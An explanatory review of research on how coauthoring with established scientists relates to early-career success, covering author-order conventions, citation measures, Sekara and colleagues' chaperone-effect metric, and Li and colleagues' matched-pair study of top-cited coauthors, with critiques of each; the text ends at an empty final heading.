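# Coauthoring with established researchers and the chaperone effect on early careers

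## How papers assign credit, and why an early coauthor might matter

The science of science uses publication records to study how researchers work and how their careers turn out. One of its subjects is coauthorship between junior and established researchers. Researchers have found that junior scientists who publish early with a highly cited colleague collect more citations over two decades than similar peers who did not. They have also found that in some journals, especially the most prestigious, an unexpectedly large share of senior authors first appeared there as junior coauthors. They disagree about why. The senior colleague may have taught the junior something, lent a reputation or continued to provide opportunities, or the juniors who found such colleagues may have been stronger to begin with.

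### Author order

Ludo Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, found that 89% of the 2011 publications in the Web of Science, a large citation database, had more than one author, up from 66% in 1981. Readers who want to know who did what therefore start with the author list. By convention in most sciences, the first author, usually an early-career researcher, did most of the work, and the last author is the principal investigator (PI), the senior scientist responsible for the project. Everyone else is listed in between, usually in order of decreasing contribution. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) reports that researchers in data visualization and human-computer interaction call this "sentinel" order.

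Promotion committees read author lists the same way. *Scholarship in Emergency Medicine*, a guide for junior academics, says the last author typically gets about as much credit as the first, because committees assume the last author supplied the ideas and the money.

The convention reflects real work reasonably well for first and last authors. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimates who wrote what in 411,808 papers from the LaTeX macros (typesetting shortcuts that authors define for themselves) in the source files. First authors wrote the most, and in large teams last authors wrote more than middle authors. These estimates cover only writing, which is one part of the work.

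Credit is harder to judge for authors in the middle of the list. Tscharntke, Hochberg and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Author Sequence and Credit for Contributions in Multiauthored Publications* that teams have traditionally ordered the later names by contribution, by alphabet or by reverse seniority, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Mongeon, Smith and colleagues (2017) warned in *The rise of the middle author* that some middle authors make major contributions that the usual reading of author order misses. Researchers who calculate credit from author lists therefore have to guess at the middle authors' shares. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) gives the largest share to the first author and the next largest to the last, then calculates the middle authors' shares twice, once decreasing down the list and once equal, to see whether the results change.

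Mathematicians mostly list authors by surname, as do many economists and particle physicists, so readers can't tell from a name's position who led the work. Some lists are alphabetical only by chance. Two authors ranked by contribution will land in alphabetical order half the time, and for n authors the chance is 1/n!, which is one in six for three authors and practically zero for ten. Waltman corrected for chance by giving each paper the score (a − 1/n!) / (1 − 1/n!), where a is 1 if the names are in alphabetical order and 0 if they are not. The average score estimates the share of papers whose authors intentionally used alphabetical order. For 2007–2011, he estimated 73.3% in mathematics, 58.0% in economics, 56.7% in particle physics and 32.6% in the theory and methods branch of computer science. Across all of science, the figure was 3.7% in 2011, down from 8.9% in 1981.

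The last author is usually the senior one in biology, but often isn't in mathematics. Fundamental physics falls between the two. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) reports that 79% of two-author papers in that field list their authors alphabetically, yet the last author had the longer career in 54% of such papers and the first author in 40%.

Alphabetical order does not protect junior authors from comparison with better-known colleagues. According to earlier work cited in *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), readers tend to assume that the more established author deserves more of the credit when author order gives them no clue.

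### Citations as the measure of success

Most researchers who compare scientists' careers use citations, the references that later papers make to a scientist's work. Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for this in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*: databases record citations consistently across disciplines, and institutions already use them to rank and promote people.

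Raw citation counts need adjusting because older papers have had more time to be cited. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (2026) counts only citations from the first ten years after publication, leaves out self-citations and divides each paper's count by the average for its year. It also looks at outcomes that do not depend on citations, such as whether a researcher ever became a PI (defined as having at least three last-author papers) and how many years that took.

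Even a well-adjusted citation count measures attention. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that scientists also cite papers to criticise them or as routine background. It adds that academics usually define research quality by rigour, originality and significance, and only significance has a plausible link to citation counts.

Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade research that universities submit, allows a direct comparison between citations and expert judgment. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) describes an analysis of 149,670 outputs from the 2014 round. The rank correlation between panel score and citations was 0.382 for papers published in 2008 and 0.154 for papers from 2013, which had had little time to be cited. Squaring the larger figure suggests that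 citations account for about 15% of the variation in how the panels ranked the older papers. The panels could also see who wrote each paper, so their grades are an imperfect measure of quality too. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) adds that the value of citations as an indicator varies greatly by field, and that they have none in some of the arts and humanities.

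If readers cite a paper because they recognise a name on it, a famous coauthor raises the junior researcher's citation count without improving their work, and a study that uses citations as its outcome will count the increase as success. Siler, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals*, treat citations as a sign of attention and use, not necessarily of inherent quality. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which concerns peer review, adjusts each paper's citations for its authors' existing following.

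### The Matthew effect and the laureates' apprentices

Sociologists worried about this well before they had the data to measure it. Robert Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on his colleague Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists get too little. Merton named this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more.

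He found it when a famous scientist and an obscure one independently made the same discovery, and when a paper's coauthors had very unequal reputations. A laureate in chemistry said that people who see his name on a paper tend to remember it and forget the others. Some laureates tried to compensate by putting their own names last, but one expected that readers would "credit me anyway for the whole thing."

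Merton thought this testimony persuasive because it came from people who had benefited and had no grievance to air, but it is still testimony. He conceded that almost nobody knew how often journal editors and referees judged a paper by its author, and he could offer only a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a manuscript that was missing Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

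In Merton's account of how the "rich get richer" in science, a famous coauthor at first reduces the credit a junior scientist receives. One laureate in medicine said that when a job candidate has published only with a well-known scientist, the people hiring wonder how much of the work was the candidate's own.

But the established coauthor's name also helps get the paper read, which matters because, by an estimate Merton cited, any one chemist reads only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Junior coauthors can also regain the lost credit if they go on to do significant independent work, because colleagues then revise their view of the earlier papers and the old association becomes an asset. Juniors who never do such work stay invisible, and a study that follows only people who remained in science will miss them.

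Merton also reported that 34 of 55 American laureates had worked as young men under a total of 46 Nobel prize winners. Zuckerman developed the subject in her book *Scientific Elite* (1977), for which she interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States. *Social stratification in science* (2024) recounts her finding that 30 of 71 American laureates had been apprentices of ten laureate masters.

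These figures are weak evidence that training under a laureate helps someone win. They cover only winners, so they leave out laureates' apprentices who did not win. They also have no comparison group of equally able students who trained elsewhere.

Zuckerman thought apprenticeship worked first through selection and then through teaching. She described a "bilateral associative selection", in which ambitious students look for the leaders of their field while the leaders look for outstanding students. According to Merton, the laureates most valued learning which problems were important, and ranked this above any technique. One had learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment could be at least as difficult as an important one.

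Apprentices whose first work succeeded then got privileged access to resources and openings. Years later their masters nominated them for the Nobel prize and often lobbied hard for them, so the prize is a poor independent test of what the apprentices had learned. Elisabeth Crawford, a historian who worked in the Nobel archives, criticized the prize as a measure of success more directly, arguing that little separates American laureates from their leading colleagues except a series of decisions by committees in Sweden.

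### Two modern findings and four explanations

Large publication databases later allowed researchers to study ordinary scientists as well as prizewinners. *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing* (Sekara, Deville and colleagues, 2018) sorted the last authors in each of 386 journals by whether they had published in that journal before, and in what position. The chaperone effect is the paper's finding that in biology, medicine and especially big multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, last authors who had previously appeared in the journal only as junior authors were more common, relative to complete newcomers, than they would be if author names were ordered at random.

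Li and colleagues paired junior researchers with similar early records. In each pair, only one had coauthored a paper with a top-cited scientist within three years of their own first paper. Top-cited scientists were the 5% most cited in their discipline that year. In all four disciplines studied, the researchers with a top-cited coauthor received more citations on average over the first twenty years of their careers.

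The chaperone effect and the early-coauthor advantage are separate findings, though both involve a junior researcher who benefits from a senior one. The chaperone effect describes who gets to be last author in a particular journal, and the senior colleague on the earlier paper need not be famous. The early-coauthor advantage is about careers and does not require the junior researcher to return to any particular journal.

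A biologist who is a middle author on a *Science* paper under a little-known PI, and years later publishes there as last author, counts toward the chaperone effect but not the early-coauthor advantage. The reverse is true of a chemist who writes one paper with a top-cited scientist in a journal he never publishes in again.

Four explanations could lie behind either finding. All of them already appear, in some form, in what Merton and Zuckerman heard from the laureates.

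| Explanation | What it holds | Prediction that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Able juniors are more likely to get prominent coauthors and would have done well anyway. | When chance decides who gets the prominent coauthor, the advantage disappears. |
| Training | Juniors learn skills from senior coauthors that they keep using. | Juniors who got a strong senior coauthor by chance do better work under blind review, including on later papers without that coauthor. |
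| Borrowed credibility | A well-known coauthor's name makes others judge, accept or notice the junior's work more favourably. | The advantage vanishes when reviewers and readers cannot see the names. |
| Continued access | The first senior coauthor leads to further collaborations, references and opportunities. | The advantage shrinks when the senior colleague dies or leaves the field and the junior loses those contacts. |

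The training prediction involves chance because blind review alone cannot distinguish training from selection. Blind review, in which referees do not know who wrote the paper, removes the influence of a famous name, but a gifted junior researcher will write good papers whoever taught her. Separating the two explanations requires a natural experiment, an outside event such as a sudden death that changes who works with whom for reasons unrelated to ability.

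Continued access causes a similar difficulty. Siler and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms behind the Matthew effect: more favourable evaluations, which are close to borrowed credibility, and more resources, which are close to continued access. Better resources can lead to better papers, and those would pass blind review too.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A strong student may find a strong adviser, learn from him, and meet his colleagues. How much each explanation contributes still matters, because it changes the advice for junior researchers. If selection accounts for most of the advantage, they gain little by seeking out a famous coauthor. If training does, they gain more from the best teacher than from the best-known researcher, who may be a different person.

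The same question arises in AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many newcomers enter it through mentor-matched fellowships, which are funded programmes lasting several months that pair an early-career researcher with an established one to produce a project or paper. MATS, based in Berkeley and London, is a large example. Applicants look for mentors they admire, mentors look for the most promising applicants, and the resulting paper may carry both names. This closely resembles the mutual search that Zuckerman described. A funder therefore cannot tell from a list of successful alumni whether such a programme taught them anything or only selected people who were already promising.

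## The chaperone effect: publishing in a journal as a junior before doing so as a senior

Scientists often ask each other whether anyone can publish in *Nature* without having published there before, and Sekara and colleagues tried to find out. They had no data on rejected papers, so they could not compare the success rates of newcomers and previously published researchers. Instead, they checked whether the PI of each accepted paper had published in the same journal before, and in what position in the author list.

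### Three kinds of PI

Sekara and colleagues used Web of Science records from 1960 to 2012. They kept only journals with at least ten years of papers, at least 1,000 papers in total and at least 100 a year, which left 386 journals. Three are multidisciplinary (*Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), and the rest cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology or medicine. They report a total of 6.1 million papers, though their counts for the separate fields add up to about 5.7 million.

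They then sorted each journal's PIs into three groups: new PIs had never published in the journal before, chaperoned PIs had published there but never as last author, and established PIs had already been last author there. In their example, F. J. Weissing was a new PI in 1999, when he was last author on his first *Nature* paper, and an established PI when he was last author there again in 2007. O. Leimar, a coauthor on the 2007 paper, was last author of a *Nature* paper a year later and so counts as a chaperoned PI.

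These labels depend only on a scientist's position in the author list. A 60-year-old professor who helps with the statistics on a colleague's *Nature* paper and later leads one of her own counts as a chaperoned PI, just as a former doctoral student would.

The mix of the three groups varies a lot between journals. New PIs are the largest group in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Established PIs dominate *Physical Review D*, a specialised physics journal, and their share has grown. *Nature* changed most, with the share of new PIs falling markedly over the last ten years of the data. Chaperoned PIs made up only about 10 to 20% of last authors in all three journals, though their share rose slightly in *Nature* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Sekara and colleagues concluded that it was becoming harder to publish in *Nature* without having done so before. They also offered another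 explanation, that more scientists now specialise in writing for prestigious general journals.

### Measuring the effect

The basic measure, c, is the number of chaperoned PIs divided by the number of new PIs. It excludes established PIs. If a journal publishes 100 papers, 50 by established PIs, 20 by new PIs and 30 by chaperoned PIs, its c is 30/20 = 1.5.

This value of c is hard to interpret on its own because chance can produce it. Suppose every paper has n authors, listed in random order. A scientist who publishes two papers in the journal has a 1/n chance of being last on the earlier one, which makes her a new PI. Her chance of being last on only the later one, which makes her a chaperoned PI, is (1 − 1/n) × 1/n. Dividing the second probability by the first gives an expected c of 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 for teams of five. If she publishes three papers, the expected ratio rises to 0.8 + 0.64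 = 1.44. A journal with large teams and authors who publish there often can therefore have a c well above 1 even if its senior authors have not guided its junior ones.

Sekara and colleagues corrected for this with a null model, an artificial version of the data that contains only chance. They shuffled the order of the names on every paper and calculated the ratio again, calling the result c_random. Shuffling preserves the size of each team and the number of papers each person wrote, and it destroys any meaning in the order. The magnitude of the chaperone effect is then

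C = c / c_random

If shuffling the invented journal gives a ratio of 0.9, its C is 1.5 / 0.9, or about 1.67. The ratio of chaperoned to new PIs is then about two thirds higher than expected by chance. If shuffling gives 1.5, C is 1 and the journal shows no effect.

C can also be above 1 when newcomers outnumber chaperoned PIs, so a high C does not mean that newcomers are rare. For example, a journal with 40 new PIs, 20 chaperoned PIs and a shuffled ratio of 0.3 has a c of 0.5 and, again, a C of about 1.67.

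Shuffling is a poor baseline for fields that list authors by surname. An author's surname largely fixes their position there, with Zhang nearly always last and Adams almost never, so few people move into last place over time. Sekara and colleagues therefore built a second null model by sorting every author list alphabetically, which gives a ratio c_alphabet. They report that the resulting measure, C_alphabet, clusters around 0.5 in every field because of the mathematics of the null model.

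They define C_alphabet as c / c_alphabet, but c differs between fields, so a value near 0.5 in every field fits c_alphabet / c_random much better. The example of two five-author papers supports this. If surnames are spread evenly over the alphabet, alphabetical order gives a ratio of 4/9, a little over half of the 0.8 that random order gives. C would then be roughly 0.5 in a field that always lists authors alphabetically and 1 in a field that lists them at random.

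### Results by field

The table gives the average C for each group of journals over the last 12 years of the data. It also gives the share of papers that list their authors alphabetically, whether by choice or by accident.

| Field | Journals | Average C | Papers in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26 | 0.73 | 75.1% |
| Physics | 117 | 0.91 | 30.9% |
| Chemistry | 72 | 1.01 | 23.3% |
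| Medicine | 128 | 1.21 | 14.4% |
| Biology | 40 | 1.41 | 17.7% |
| Multidisciplinary | 3 | 1.68 | 20.8% |

Sekara and colleagues count a field as showing a chaperone effect when C is above 1. Medicine, biology and the multidisciplinary journals meet this criterion, chemistry is at the level of chance, and physics and mathematics are below it. The low figure for mathematics is weak evidence about whether young mathematicians need an introduction to a journal, because most mathematics papers list their authors alphabetically. Sekara and colleagues acknowledged that alphabetical ordering probably explains part of the low figure. They also repeated the whole analysis without alphabetically ordered papers, and their conclusions held.

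The ranking of the other fields has a more serious problem. The fields with a high C are largely those that list the senior author last, so people in them start their careers higher up the author list and end them in last place. A biologist who publishes in the same journal at 28 and at 45 will usually have moved in that direction, whether or not the earlier paper helped her get the later one accepted. Shuffling erases this ordinary career progression, which therefore accounts for part of any C above 1.

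The multidisciplinary journals publish physics and chemistry as well as biology, yet their C is higher than that of the biology journals. The seniority convention probably doesn't fully explain this, although the figure is based on three journals.

### Becoming a last author in *Nature*

Sekara and colleagues calculated the probability that a scientist who has published in a journal only in junior positions eventually becomes a last author there. In *Nature* this was 10% after one junior paper and nearly 20% after four. In *Physical Review D* it was 25% after one, and further junior papers made no difference. The researchers had no data on rejected papers, so they could not calculate how much a junior paper improves the odds of acceptance.

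They took the rise in *Nature* as a sign that experience with the journal matters, but people leaving science could produce the same rise. The calculation makes no allowance for scientists who quit after a single student paper in *Nature* and so never become last authors there. Suppose that half of the scientists with one junior paper quit, that none of those with four do, and that everyone who stays has a 20% chance of becoming a last author. The observed probabilities would then be 10% and 20%, even if experience with the journal had no effect.

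If leavers alone explained the pattern, the probability in *Physical Review D* should rise too, and it doesn't. But that journal is a doubtful comparison. It covers particle physics, gravitation and cosmology, and Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues (2019) note in *Taking Census of Physics* that authors in high-energy physics and astrophysics are usually listed alphabetically because the teams are so large. When authors are listed alphabetically, gaining experience doesn't make them more likely to be listed last.

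### Do newcomers write better papers?

Sekara and colleagues also compared the citations that *Nature* papers received in their first five years. They expected new PIs' papers to be cited most, because if *Nature* is harder for newcomers to get into, those who succeed should have had unusually important results.

They found that papers by new PIs received about half as many citations on average as papers by chaperoned or established PIs, and that those two groups were indistinguishable. The pattern held for *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* combined. The differences tended to be smaller in specialised journals.

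This is evidence against the idea that *Nature*'s editors hold unknown authors to a higher standard, at least if citations measure that standard. It is weaker evidence that chaperoned PIs have learned to do better science. Counting citations over five years gives every paper the same amount of time, but it does not adjust for some fields having far more researchers who could cite a paper. If newcomers to *Nature* more often come from small fields, their papers will get fewer citations than equally good papers from larger fields. Readers may also pay more attention to names they know, as Merton's laureates suspected.

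### Does the senior colleague pass on a skill?

Sekara and colleagues favoured training as the explanation. They argued that a scientist who has been through the process once knows how to frame a result for the journal's readers, what tone to take in the cover letter, how to organise the supplementary material and how to deal with editors. They concluded from their results that juniors learn from senior colleagues how to publish in certain journals.

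That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They wrote that they "do not account for the fact that good protégés tend to find good mentors," so selection remains a possible explanation. They added that they could not identify from their data which part of experience matters.

The data also leave out rejected papers, so the acceptance rates are unknown. In the invented journal with 30 chaperoned and 20 new PIs, perhaps 300 former juniors and 1,000 newcomers submitted papers, which gives acceptance rates of 10% and 2%. Or perhaps 600 former juniors and 400 newcomers submitted, and the journal accepted 5% of each. In the second case, the earlier paper made people more likely to submit, or kept them working on topics that suit the journal, but gave them no advantage with editors or referees. Even a real difference in acceptance rates might come from editors favouring people they know. *Reputation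 shortcoming in academic publishing* reports that authors with a longer record in an editor's family of journals published more in the editor's own journal after the editor was appointed.

Name matching adds some noise. Sekara and colleagues reduced each name to a surname and initials, so that John Smith became "smith,j", and treated identical entries in the same journal as one person. If two people share an entry, a newcomer can look chaperoned or established. If one person uses a middle initial only sometimes, a returning author can look new. They expected few errors because two people publishing in the same journal would also have to share a field. That argument fails for *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, which publish work from many fields and show the largest effect. The shuffled data contain the same mistaken matches, so C should cancel some of the error.

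### Repeat authors in economics and the general science journals

Siler and colleagues tested the chaperone effect using different definitions and only US-based authors. Their data cover 154,784 papers in 347 economics journals from 1980 to 2017, and 134,030 papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Because many economists list authors alphabetically, Siler and colleagues defined a paper's senior author as the one with the most earlier papers in that journal, and broke ties at random.

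For each scientist, they found their first paper as senior author in a given journal and checked whether the scientist had already published there with someone more senior. Ties aside, a scientist without such a chaperone must have been new to the journal. Everyone else on the paper must have been new too, because otherwise someone else would have been the senior author. The test therefore compares teams that are entirely new to a journal with teams led by someone who first published there with a more senior colleague.

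Siler and colleagues scored each paper by the logarithm of its citations, relative to other papers from the same journal and year. The logarithm kept a few very highly cited papers from dominating. First-time senior authors without a chaperone scored lower across all the journals. The gap was widest in the high-status economics journals and slightly wider in *PNAS* than in *Nature* or *Science*.

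The result is in the same direction as the one Sekara and colleagues found in *Nature*, extends the pattern to economics, and doesn't depend on who comes last in the author list. But both results come from comparing people who may have differed from the start.

Another result from Siler and colleagues makes the simplest form of the training explanation harder to accept. If scientists get better at writing for a journal with experience, their later papers there should be cited more. But Siler and colleagues found that a senior author's first paper in a journal tends to be their most cited there, and that citations decline with each further paper. The decline was much steeper in elite economics journals. Petersen and Penner (2014), in *Inequality and cumulative advantage in science careers*, had already found a similar tendency among scientists who published repeatedly in top journals, even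 as the gaps between their papers grew shorter. They studied only people with rare names, so the pattern is unlikely to come from mistaking one author for another.

Repeat authors nevertheless receive more citations than debut authors on average. The two facts are compatible because not everyone returns. Suppose one economist's debut gets 100 citations and her next paper in the journal gets 80, while two others publish debuts with 20 citations each and never come back. The average debut has about 47 citations and the average repeat paper has 80, even though the only person who returned received fewer citations the second time. *Cumulative Advantage in Scientific Visibility* (Siler, Sugimoto and Larivière, 2018), an earlier analysis of the economics journals, found that citations peaked at the fourth repeat paper when all authors were pooled, but fell from the debut onward when individual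 scientists were followed.

In the later study, Siler and colleagues found that authors whose papers were better cited were more likely to publish in the journal again as the senior author. So selection continues after an author's first paper in the journal, and it raises the average for returning authors even if they have learned nothing.

The decline does not rule out learning, though. If journals invite back people whose debuts did exceptionally well, some of those debuts were lucky, and the next paper will usually be less lucky, which could hide a real improvement in skill. Skill at getting papers accepted may also do little for how often people cite them, and the tacit knowledge that Sekara and colleagues describe, such as how to write a cover letter, mostly helps with acceptance.

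### From journals to fields: a census of physics

Battiston and colleagues extended the idea from journals to areas of research. They reconstructed the careers of 135,877 physicists who had published at least five papers between 1985 and 2015, and sorted the papers into nine subfields using the American Physical Society's classification codes and citation patterns. They counted a physicist as chaperoned if at least one coauthor on her first paper in a subfield had already published in that subfield.

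This definition is much looser than the one for journals. The experienced coauthor does not have to be highly cited, unlike the top scientists in Li and colleagues' study, and could even be another student with a single earlier paper. The newcomer never has to become a last author.

On average across the subfields, 82% of physicists entered with a chaperone. The share was above 90% in high-energy physics, nuclear physics and condensed matter physics, and 74% in astrophysics and interdisciplinary physics.

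Large facilities may account for part of the difference. An experimental particle physicist needs an accelerator, and the people who run accelerators have already published in the field, so a newcomer has to work with them even if they teach her little. This effect was strong when the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, opened. Of the physicists who first published in high-energy physics in 2010, 76% did so on papers connected with the collider. Such papers can have hundreds of authors or more, so at least one coauthor is almost certain to be experienced.

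The chaperone effect also depends on when researchers enter a subfield. Physicists who move into interdisciplinary physics or astrophysics typically do so six or seven years into their careers, about twice as late as those who move into high-energy, nuclear or condensed matter physics. By then they have usually had a mentor in another subfield and can often explore the new one without close supervision. Interdisciplinary physics also commonly involves computational work, which costs less than experiments.

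Battiston and colleagues argued that large collaborations do not explain the high figure for high-energy physics. To check, they replaced the yes-or-no measure with the average fraction of a newcomer's coauthors who had already published in the subfield. Across the nine subfields, the two measures had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means exactly proportional. This check is weak because, when the numbers all lie between about 0.74 and 1, comparing them with nine identical numbers also gives about 0.99. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so the new measure could have been half as large in every subfield without changing the result.

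The census also has no chance baseline, unlike the study of journals. If a share p of the people writing papers in a subfield have published there before, and a newcomer's coauthors are drawn at random from those people, the probability that at least one coauthor on an n-author paper is experienced is 1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1). With p at one half, a newcomer has a 75% chance of being chaperoned on a three-author paper and a 94% chance on a five-author paper. Team size alone might therefore produce an average of 82%.

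Battiston and colleagues suggested that a chaperone passes on skills and knowledge that help later in a career. They did not compare the later careers of physicists who entered a subfield with a chaperone and those who entered without one, so the census cannot show whether a chaperone helped.

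## Early papers with top-cited scientists and careers twenty years later

The census of physics covered newcomers only until they entered a subfield. Li and colleagues, who found the early-coauthor advantage, followed junior researchers for twenty years.

### Who the study covers

Li and colleagues used Web of Science data on articles and reviews published since 1970 in four disciplines. For physics they used the nine journals of the American Physical Society, for chemistry the 42 journals of the American Chemical Society, and for cell biology and neuroscience 53 and 59 journals, respectively, with at least 10,000 citations each. None of these lists includes *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS*, the three journals with the largest chaperone effect. A physicist whose only early paper with a top-cited scientist appeared in *Nature* therefore counts as having no top-cited coauthor. Errors like this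 would usually make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

Li and colleagues set the junior period at three years because they expected that to roughly cover a doctorate. They defined success as being top-cited in the twentieth year of a career. More than 95% of the researchers who entered the top-cited 5% of their discipline stayed there until the end of their careers.

The study included only researchers who started between 1980 and 1998, had careers of at least 20 years, and published at least ten papers and at least one every five years. There were 22,601 of them: 6,682 in physics, 6,439 in neuroscience, 6,304 in chemistry and 3,176 in cell biology. In their twentieth year, 24.8% were top-cited. This is far above 5%, presumably because the 5% refers to everyone who publishes in the discipline, including people who left after a paper or two, while the study included only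 people with long, steady careers.

### The raw gap

Of the 22,601 researchers, 15,495 had no top-cited coauthor in their first three years, 4,573 had one and 2,533 had several. Bothwell (2019) reported in *Marrying up in co-authorship helps young scientists rise to top* that 19.1% of those with none became top-cited, compared with 32.5% of those with one and 45.3% of those with several. About 37% of those with at least one became top-cited, nearly twice the rate of those with none.

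Juniors with top-cited coauthors also tended to have other early advantages, such as a place at a more prestigious institution. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether each junior was in the top 10% of her discipline and starting year for institutional prestige, number of papers or citations received during the first three years. At least 70% of juniors were in none of these groups, since three groups of 10% can cover at most 30% of people. Among these juniors, 27.2% of those with a top-cited coauthor became top-cited, compared with 15.7% of those without one.

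Juniors in the top tenth on all three measures had a better than 75% chance of becoming top-cited, and having a top-cited coauthor made no difference. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the strongest beginners will probably succeed whoever they write with. But few people are in the top tenth on all three measures, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. A junior's early citations may also already include some benefit from a famous coauthor's name.

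### Matched pairs

To compare individuals, Li and colleagues used propensity score matching. They estimated each junior's probability of having a top-cited coauthor from her institutional prestige, number of papers and citations, all from the first three years. They then paired juniors who had such a coauthor with juniors who had a similar probability but no such coauthor. They restricted the matching to juniors with no more than ten early citations, who made up 84% of the pool and whom they expected to benefit most.

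The matching produced 4,875 pairs whose members were similar on the traits it used. In physics, for example, the juniors with a top-cited coauthor had on average 3.35 early papers and 4.22 early citations, and their matched partners had 3.25 and 4.19. The table shows what happened afterwards. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for juniors with an early top-cited coauthor and the second is for their partners.

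| Discipline | Matched pairs | Citations over 20 years | Citations per paper from years 4–20 | Different top-cited coauthors in years 4–20 | Collaborations with top-cited scientists in years 4–20 | Pairs in which the junior with the top-cited coauthor had more citations per later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 362 / 282 | 14.39 / 11.56 | 3.61 / 2.72 | 5.37 / 4.05 | 48.1% |
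| Chemistry | 1,443 | 301 / 246 | 7.61 / 6.67 | 4.85 / 2.93 | 10.71 / 5.97 | 52.3% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 383 / 326 | 12.23 / 10.12 | 3.49 / 2.53 | 6.91 / 4.98 | 48.4% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 394 / 288 | 10.14 / 8.59 | 4.29 / 2.68 | 9.73 / 6.15 | 56.0% |

The advantage in citations per later paper ranges from 14% in chemistry to 24% in cell biology. In physics it is 18%, but physicists with an early top-cited coauthor received 38% more citations in total from their later papers, so they must also have written roughly 17% more papers. The results held when Li and colleagues matched people on their first five years instead of three.

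The last column of the table comes from an earlier version of the study, *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019). The junior researcher with the top-cited coauthor collected more citations over 20 years than the other member of the pair in 56% to 61% of pairs, depending on the discipline. But in cell biology and neuroscience, that researcher had more citations per later paper in only 48% of pairs. The difference is clearly significant only in physics.

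A few very high values can give a group a higher average even when most of its members do worse than the people they are paired with. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, the junior with the famous coauthor gets 9 citations per paper and her match gets 10, and that in the tenth pair they get 40 and 10. The averages are 12.1 and 10, although the junior with the famous coauthor did better in only one pair. Outside physics, the advantage in citations per paper may similarly come from a minority of juniors with very successful papers, and the typical junior may have gained little by this measure.

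In the published article, Li and colleagues added a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of everyone in the two groups and so is not sensitive to a few extreme values. It also found highly significant differences in citations per paper in all four disciplines. This is hard to reconcile with the pair comparisons in cell biology and neuroscience, because juniors with top-cited coauthors should have won clearly more than half of the pairs if they generally ranked higher.

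### Working with top-cited scientists again

In years 4 to 20, juniors who had an early top-cited coauthor also had more collaborations with top-cited scientists than their matched peers, by 79% in chemistry, 58% in physics, 39% in neuroscience and 33% in cell biology. They worked with more different top-cited scientists as well. Li and colleagues excluded the top-cited coauthors from the first three years, so the gap does not come from juniors who kept writing with the same person.

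These figures make sense as totals for the whole period. Li and colleagues describe them as rates per paper, but that is hard to believe because it would put more than ten appearances by top-cited scientists on the average chemistry paper. People who publish more have more chances to collaborate, but the chemists with an early top-cited coauthor wrote less than 10% more papers than their partners, which is far too little to explain 79% more collaborations.

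The junior researcher with the early top-cited coauthor had more of these later collaborations in about 59% of pairs in physics and 60% in chemistry. In cell biology the figure was 53%, which could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues concluded that the early advantage grows by a "rich-get-richer" mechanism, in which one paper with a top-cited scientist leads a junior researcher to more such papers and eventually to becoming top-cited. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that some juniors have qualities that attract top-cited coauthors both at the start of their careers and later.

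### Why the odds ratios look small

Li and colleagues also ran a logistic regression in each discipline, controlling for juniors' institutional prestige, papers and citations in their first three years. They estimated that having an early top-cited coauthor was associated with higher odds of becoming top-cited, by 19% in cell biology, 15% in chemistry, and 14% in neuroscience and physics.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 19.1% chance means odds of 0.24, and a 37% chance means odds of 0.59, so the raw odds ratio for all juniors is about 2.5. For juniors who were not in any top tenth, the rise from 15.7% to 27.2% gives an odds ratio of 2.0. The odds ratio from the regression is much smaller.

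Most of the drop comes from adjusting for other predictors of success. Junior researchers with top-cited coauthors also tended to have better institutions, more papers and more early citations, so the regression attributes part of the gap to those advantages. Adjusting for early citations is right if they are a sign of ability, but if a famous name on a first paper brought them in, the adjustment removes part of the effect under study. The regression also includes the strongest beginners, for whom a top-cited coauthor seemed to make no difference.

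The size of the odds ratios also depends on whether Li and colleagues standardised their predictors, that is, rescaled each one so that a unit equals one standard deviation. They do not say in either the article or the preprint. About 31% of the juniors had a top-cited coauthor, and a yes-or-no variable with that share has a standard deviation of about 0.46. If they did standardise, one unit would be less than half the difference between having such a coauthor and not having one.

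If the predictors are not standardised, the odds ratios of 1.14 and 1.19 directly compare juniors with and without an early top-cited coauthor. If they are standardised, each ratio has to be raised to the power 1/0.46 to make that comparison, which gives about 1.33 and 1.46. For a junior who would otherwise have a 19.1% chance of becoming top-cited, an early top-cited coauthor would raise the chance to 21–22% in the first case and 24–26% in the second. Both are well below the raw 37%.

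### What the matching leaves out

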